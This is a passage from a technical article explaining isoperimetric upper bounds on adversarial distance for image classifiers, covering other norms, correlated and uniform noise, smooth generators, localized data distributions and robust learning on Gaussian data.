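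The bound can expose a weak attack, because if the measured median is well above the cap, the attack must have missed closer errors. Ford and colleagues suggest a similar check for published defences. They tested several ImageNet defences that had seemed to work only because they deprived attacks of useful gradients, and none reduced the error rate under Gaussian noise. The check is not conclusive for clean pictures, as the adversarially trained MNIST network showed.

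Ford and colleagues compared the distances from clean pictures to errors with the linear formula's predictions. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Each plotted point was the median of 50 pictures, so the overall agreement is weaker evidence about any single picture.

Results for individual pictures can vary a lot. The panda picture has a poodle error rate of 0.1% at σ = 0.08, so the linear formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. The attack found one at 0.189, but the "indri" error was only 0.024 away. If the indri region were a half-space at that distance, it would contain 38% of the noisy copies.

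The figures for the CIFAR-10 picture are inconsistent as printed. The paper reports that the network labelled 0.21% of noisy copies a frog at σ = 0.04, and that the linear formula predicts an error at distance 0.081. But an error rate of 0.21% gives 0.115, while 0.081 corresponds to 2.1%, so one of the numbers is probably wrong by a decimal place. The attack found an error at 0.159, farther than either prediction.

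More recent work supports the half-space model in other ways. Han and colleagues estimated error rates under noise by replacing the boundary between each pair of labels with a flat one, and their estimates were accurate for standard networks. However, using such an estimate as μ does not give an independent bound. With two classes, substituting it into −σΦ⁻¹(μ) returns the distance to the flat boundary used to calculate it.

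If the boundary is flat, a change at an angle θ to the best direction must be 1/cos θ times as long to reach the boundary. Liu and Wei tested this consequence of the model on diffusion-based defences, whose randomness sends attacks in slightly the wrong direction. The angle predicted how much harder the randomness made the attacks. The experiments concern the shape of the error region and do not measure how close the median distance comes to the isoperimetric cap.

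## Other norms, other noise and whole data distributions

The isoperimetric bound uses ℓ2 distance and assumes Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate. The same theorem also gives upper bounds on adversarial distance for other norms and many other kinds of noise. It applies to whole distributions of images too, but only under assumptions that real photographs may not meet.

### Other norms

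For p ≥ 1, the ℓp length of a change v is

‖v‖_p = (|v₁|^p + … + |vₙ|^p)^(1/p).

The ℓp length of a change is its ordinary length when p = 2 and the sum of the absolute changes in each coordinate when p = 1. As p grows, it approaches the ℓ∞ length, which is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. The common 8/255 limit on attackers is an ℓ∞ limit.

The ℓp length of a change never increases with p, so a noisy copy with an error within ℓ2 distance r also has one within ℓp distance r for every p ≥ 2. The cap −σΦ⁻¹(μ) therefore holds for all these norms, including ℓ∞, as Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) proved in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They also showed that no smaller cap is possible. A linear classifier that uses only one pixel value reaches the cap in all these norms, because the shortest change that causes an error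 alters only that value and has the same length in every norm.

For other half-spaces, the distance depends strongly on the norm. If w has ℓ2 length 1, the ℓp distance from a point to the half-space w·x ≥ b is the ℓ2 distance divided by ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ∞, the divisor is ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. If w points in a random direction, its weights have an average absolute value of about √(2/(πn)), so ‖w‖₁ is about √(2n/π), which is 44 for a CIFAR-10 image. An ℓ2 distance of 0.233 then corresponds to an ℓ∞ distance of only 0.005.

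The next table gives the distance from the clean input to the nearest error for three linear classifiers, all with n = 3,072, σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01. It ignores the limits on pixel values.

| Weights of the classifier | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel value only | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Random direction | 3.5 | 0.233 | 0.0053 |
| All values equally (brightness) | 12.9 | 0.233 | 0.0042 |

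The ℓ∞ cap is therefore correct but often very loose. At σ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that half of the noisy copies are within 8/255 of an error only if the error rate is at least 38%. If the boundary is flat and faces a random direction, errors are within about 1.3/255 at an error rate of 1%.

For p < 2, the ℓp length of a change can exceed its ℓ2 length, by a factor of up to n^(1/p − 1/2), and the argument gives only the larger cap

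−n^(1/p − 1/2) σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The brightness classifier reaches this cap for every p from 1 to 2. In ℓ1 the factor is √n, so the cap depends on the dimension, unlike the ℓ2 cap.

### Stretching the noise

A single rule covers many other kinds of noise. Suppose a map T turns a standard normal vector z into an image T(z) and is L-Lipschitz, meaning it stretches distances by at most a factor of L. Let μ be the probability that the classifier mislabels T(z).

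The vectors z that produce errors form a set of Gaussian probability μ. By the isoperimetric theorem, the t-neighbourhood of this set has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t). If z is in this neighbourhood, T(z) is within Lt of an error. Setting t = r/L gives

P[d(T(z), E) ≤ r] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/L),

and the median distance is at most −LΦ⁻¹(μ). The original bound is the case T(z) = x₀ + σz, with L = σ.

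**Correlated noise.** Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ has the form Σ^(1/2)z. This map stretches distances by at most √λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ, or equivalently the largest variance of the noise along any direction. The cap becomes

−√λ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Prescott and colleagues prove that a half-space reaches it if its boundary is perpendicular to the direction of largest variance.

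Even weak correlation can have a large effect. Suppose each of the 3,072 noise values has a standard deviation of 0.1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.01. The direction of largest variance is overall brightness, with

λ = 0.01 × (1 + 3,071 × 0.01) ≈ 0.317.

For an error rate of 1%, the cap rises from 0.233 to 1.31, although the average squared length of the noise is unchanged. For a classifier that uses a single pixel value, the nearest error is still 0.233 from the clean input.

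**Uniform noise.** The function Φ turns a standard normal variable into a uniform one on [0, 1]. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applies this map to each coordinate separately. Its slope is never more than 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4. Rescaling the map to produce uniform noise with standard deviation σ gives it a Lipschitz constant of L ≈ 1.38σ, so the cap is at most 38% higher than for Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation.

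The rule doesn't cover "pepper" noise, which either leaves a pixel unchanged or turns it black. A Lipschitz map is continuous, so it cannot produce those two values without also producing the values in between.

The argument can also start from something other than Gaussian vectors. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, starts from the set of all rotations, which has its own isoperimetric inequality, and maps each rotation to a rotated copy of one input. The results concern networks with random, untrained weights. One example is a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs and odd activation functions, meaning that negating a unit's input negates its output. With at least 95% probability, a change of 20% of the input's length is enough to flip the sign of this network's output, unless that output is exactly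 zero.

This conclusion applies to an input chosen in advance, whereas the Gaussian bound covers only typical noisy copies. The random weights are distributed the same way in every direction, so the chosen input is as typical as any of its rotated copies, but training generally destroys this symmetry.

### Pictures from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* applies the Lipschitz rule to a generator, a network that turns a random code of k standard normal numbers into a picture. If the generator is L-Lipschitz, moving the code by some distance moves the picture by at most L times that distance.

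The theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so it needs no error rate, only the share pᵢ of generated pictures that the classifier gives each label i. Pictures with any other label have a share of 1 − pᵢ. By the Lipschitz rule, a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ) + r/L) of all pictures are within r of one of them. Subtracting the pictures that already have another label leaves those with label i that can lose it. Adding these up over all the labels gives

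P[the label changes within r] ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ) + r/L) − (1 − pᵢ)].

If no label covers more than half of the pictures, the right-hand side is at least

1 − √(π/2) exp(−r²/(2L²)).

At r = 2L this is 0.83, so for any classifier, a change of length 2L alters the label of more than 80% of the pictures. If we rescale the pictures so that their average length equals that of the codes, about √k, and L stays fixed as the codes get longer, 2L becomes a tiny fraction of a picture's length.

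More labels make the pictures more vulnerable. If all labels are equally common, the median distance to a different label is at most 0.67L for two labels, 0.36L for ten and 0.20L for a thousand.

With two labels, the first inequality becomes an equality if the generator stretches every distance by exactly L and a hyperplane separates the two sets of codes. Pictures are much closer to the other label if the labels alternate between unit cubes in code space, as in a checkerboard. With 100-number codes and L = 1, at least 99% of pictures are then within 0.05 of the other label, compared with 4% when a hyperplane through the centre divides the codes.

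The paper checks the theorem against three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using a generator that turns codes of 100 numbers into pictures. The table covers two of the classifiers, which have the same design but were trained differently. It lists the size of change that is enough to alter the label of a quarter of the generated pictures, as a share of the average length of a code or picture.

| Kind of change | Theoretical cap | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
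|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the code | 1.6% | 0.30% | 0.36% |
| From one generated picture to another | 10% | 0.59% | 0.83% |
| Any change to the picture | 10% | 0.02% | 0.20% |

The cap on changes to the code, which follows from the isoperimetric theorem alone, is four to five times the measured values for these two networks. The cap is looser for pictures, partly because L describes the generator's greatest stretch rather than its typical one. The gap is widest when an attacker may also use pictures that the generator cannot produce. The theory cannot give a much lower cap in that case, because any classifier can be made at least half as robust to arbitrary changes as it is to changes between generated pictures. This is done by giving each input the label of the nearest generated picture.

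A similar argument shows that different classifiers share weaknesses. If two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of the pictures and no label covers more than 49% of them, then at least 81% of the pictures have a single change of length 2L or less that alters both classifiers' labels.

The theorem also applies to human vision if we treat a person as a classifier. If people are robust to small changes in an image, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space.

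### Pictures spread over the cube

Shafahi and colleagues don't use a generator. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the possible pictures form an n-dimensional cube. If pictures were spread evenly over this cube, the map Φ would give a version of the bound with L = 1/√(2π).

Real classes are not spread evenly, so the theorem allows the density of a class to be up to U times the even density. Suppose the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube. Then a random picture from the class is either misclassified already or within r of a wrong label, with probability at least

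1 − U Φ(−√(2π) r).

The paper also states a simpler version, 1 − U exp(−2πr²)/(2πr), which is too strong. The standard estimate of the normal tail gives exp(−πr²) in place of exp(−2πr²).

If U = 1, at least 99.4% of the pictures are within distance 1 of a wrong label or already have one. But U can be enormous in high dimensions. For example, if a class of CIFAR-10-sized pictures is spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of 0.9, its density is 0.9^(−3,072), or about 10¹⁴¹, times that of an even spread over the full cube. The formula then guarantees nothing even at r = 10, which is nearly a fifth of the distance from an all-black picture to an all-white one.

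A related result guarantees only that some picture in the class is vulnerable. If no picture in the class has a wrong label within r, the class must fit into a set of volume at most ½exp(−πr²). For r = 10 this limit is about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷, which is easy to meet in 3,072 dimensions, where even a cube with sides of 0.9 has a volume of only about 10⁻¹⁴¹.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 images. The two datasets have nearly the same dimension and ten classes each, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to the CIFAR-10 images being more varied and less concentrated in a small part of the cube.

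### Are real image classes too localized?

Pal, Sulam and Vidal turned this gap into a general objection in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023). They call a distribution localized if all but a small fraction of its pictures lie in a set of volume at most C exp(−an), where C and a are positive constants. According to *Concave Certificates* (2026), which restates their result, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized in a similar sense. Theorems that derive adversarial examples from widely spread data assume that this case does not occur.

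Two localized classes may lie next to each other, so localization alone does not make a classifier robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues explain that a stronger condition, which also requires the classes to be well separated, guarantees that a robust classifier exists. In the measurements of image classes described earlier, they found volumes that shrink at least exponentially with n.

Prescott and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without estimating volumes. They searched for a half-space that contains about 5% of CIFAR-10 pictures but has few others nearby. The best one contained 5.2% of the test pictures, and only 6.3% were in it or within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 of it. A classifier that made all its errors in this half-space would be robust on 93.7% of the pictures. A classifier with a 5% error rate therefore does not have to be fragile on this distribution of pictures.

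But it may be impossible to train such a classifier. Zhang and Evans point out in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) that the search ignores the labels. For two Gaussian clusters, one per class, the set with the least probable neighbourhood is a half-space on the far side of one cluster, where the points are easiest to classify. Real classifiers tend to err on pictures whose labels people disagree about. When Zhang and Evans restricted the search to sets with many such pictures, their estimate of the greatest possible robustness was much lower.

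The noise version of the bound avoids the localization objection because its Gaussian distribution comes from noise the experimenter adds, not from the photographs. But it covers only noisy copies of the photographs.

The noise version is compatible with localized classes. As an extreme example, suppose a collection contains only all-black and all-white CIFAR-10 pictures, and the classifier separates them by average brightness. Both classes have zero volume, and each picture is 27.7 from the boundary. At σ = 0.1, the noise error rate is Φ(−277), far too small to measure, and the isoperimetric cap is also 27.7. The theorem therefore allows the classifier to be very robust, as long as it makes almost no errors under noise.

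Assumptions about the data also affect theoretical estimates of network size. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) assume that smooth functions of the data vary as little as they do for evenly spread points on a sphere. They conclude that a classifier needs on the order of Nn parameters to fit N noisily labelled examples while keeping inputs far from its decision boundary on average. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, that is about 150 million parameters. However, they note that if the pictures lie on a lower-dimensional surface, its dimension should replace n, which could make the number far smaller.

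### Learning when the data are Gaussian

If the data themselves follow a standard normal distribution, the theorem limits how few points can lie near a classifier's decision boundary. Suppose a two-class classifier is balanced, meaning that each label covers half of the probability. The r-neighbourhood of either half has probability at least Φ(r). At least Φ(r) − 1/2 of the points are therefore outside that half but within r of it. The same holds for the other half, so the share of points within r of a different label is at least

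2Φ(r) − 1.

A hyperplane through the centre attains this minimum. The minimum is 8% at r = 0.1, 38% at r = 0.5 and 68% at r = 1. For small r, it is about 0.80r.

This result applies even to a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered data. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) contrasts such limits with theories that derive adversarial examples from ordinary test errors. One way to find these limits is to consider how far an attacker must move one class to make it overlap with another. Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have standard deviation 1 and centres 6 apart. The best classifier errs on 0.13% of unaltered points. An attacker who may move each point by 1 can shift the classes towards each other until their centres are 4 apart, and then every classifier errs on at least 2.3% of points.

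*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) addresses, for Gaussian data, the separate problem of whether a computer can find a classifier with few points near its boundary. The paper defines a classifier as having boundary profile K if, for every r, at most a share Kr of the points is within r of its boundary. A hyperplane through the centre has K ≈ 0.80, the lowest value possible for a balanced classifier. For intersections of m half-spaces, K grows only like √(ln m).

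The algorithm learns from labelled examples, whose labels may be noisy or follow no simple rule. It finds a classifier with an error rate at most ε above that of the best classifier with boundary profile K. It also guarantees that the fraction of points within r of the classifier's boundary is at most a constant times Kr. The second guarantee is new. Earlier methods reach similar accuracy by fitting a polynomial and using its sign as the label, but a constant fraction of the points can lie very near the resulting boundary.

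The new method gives the polynomial an extra coordinate a, so that it becomes Q(x, a), and uses Q(x, 0) for predictions. The idea is to require Q to change at least as fast with a as it does with x. Moving from (x, r) to (y, 0), where y is within r of x, then cannot increase Q, because the loss from lowering a outweighs any gain from changing x. The same reasoning from (x, −r) gives

Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r).

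The label is 1 if Q(x, 0) is at least some threshold and 0 otherwise. It can change within r of x only if the threshold is between the two outer values. If the average gap between those values is small, a typical random threshold therefore keeps most points away from the boundary. The full algorithm enforces the requirement approximately and combines several thresholds. Lange and colleagues credit OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol with proposing the extra coordinate.

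When Kr is no larger than about ε, the running time is roughly n^(K²/ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Algorithms that use only statistical averages over the examples cannot do much better, even when robustness is not required. For n = 3,072, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10³⁴⁹ steps, so the method is far from practical for images.
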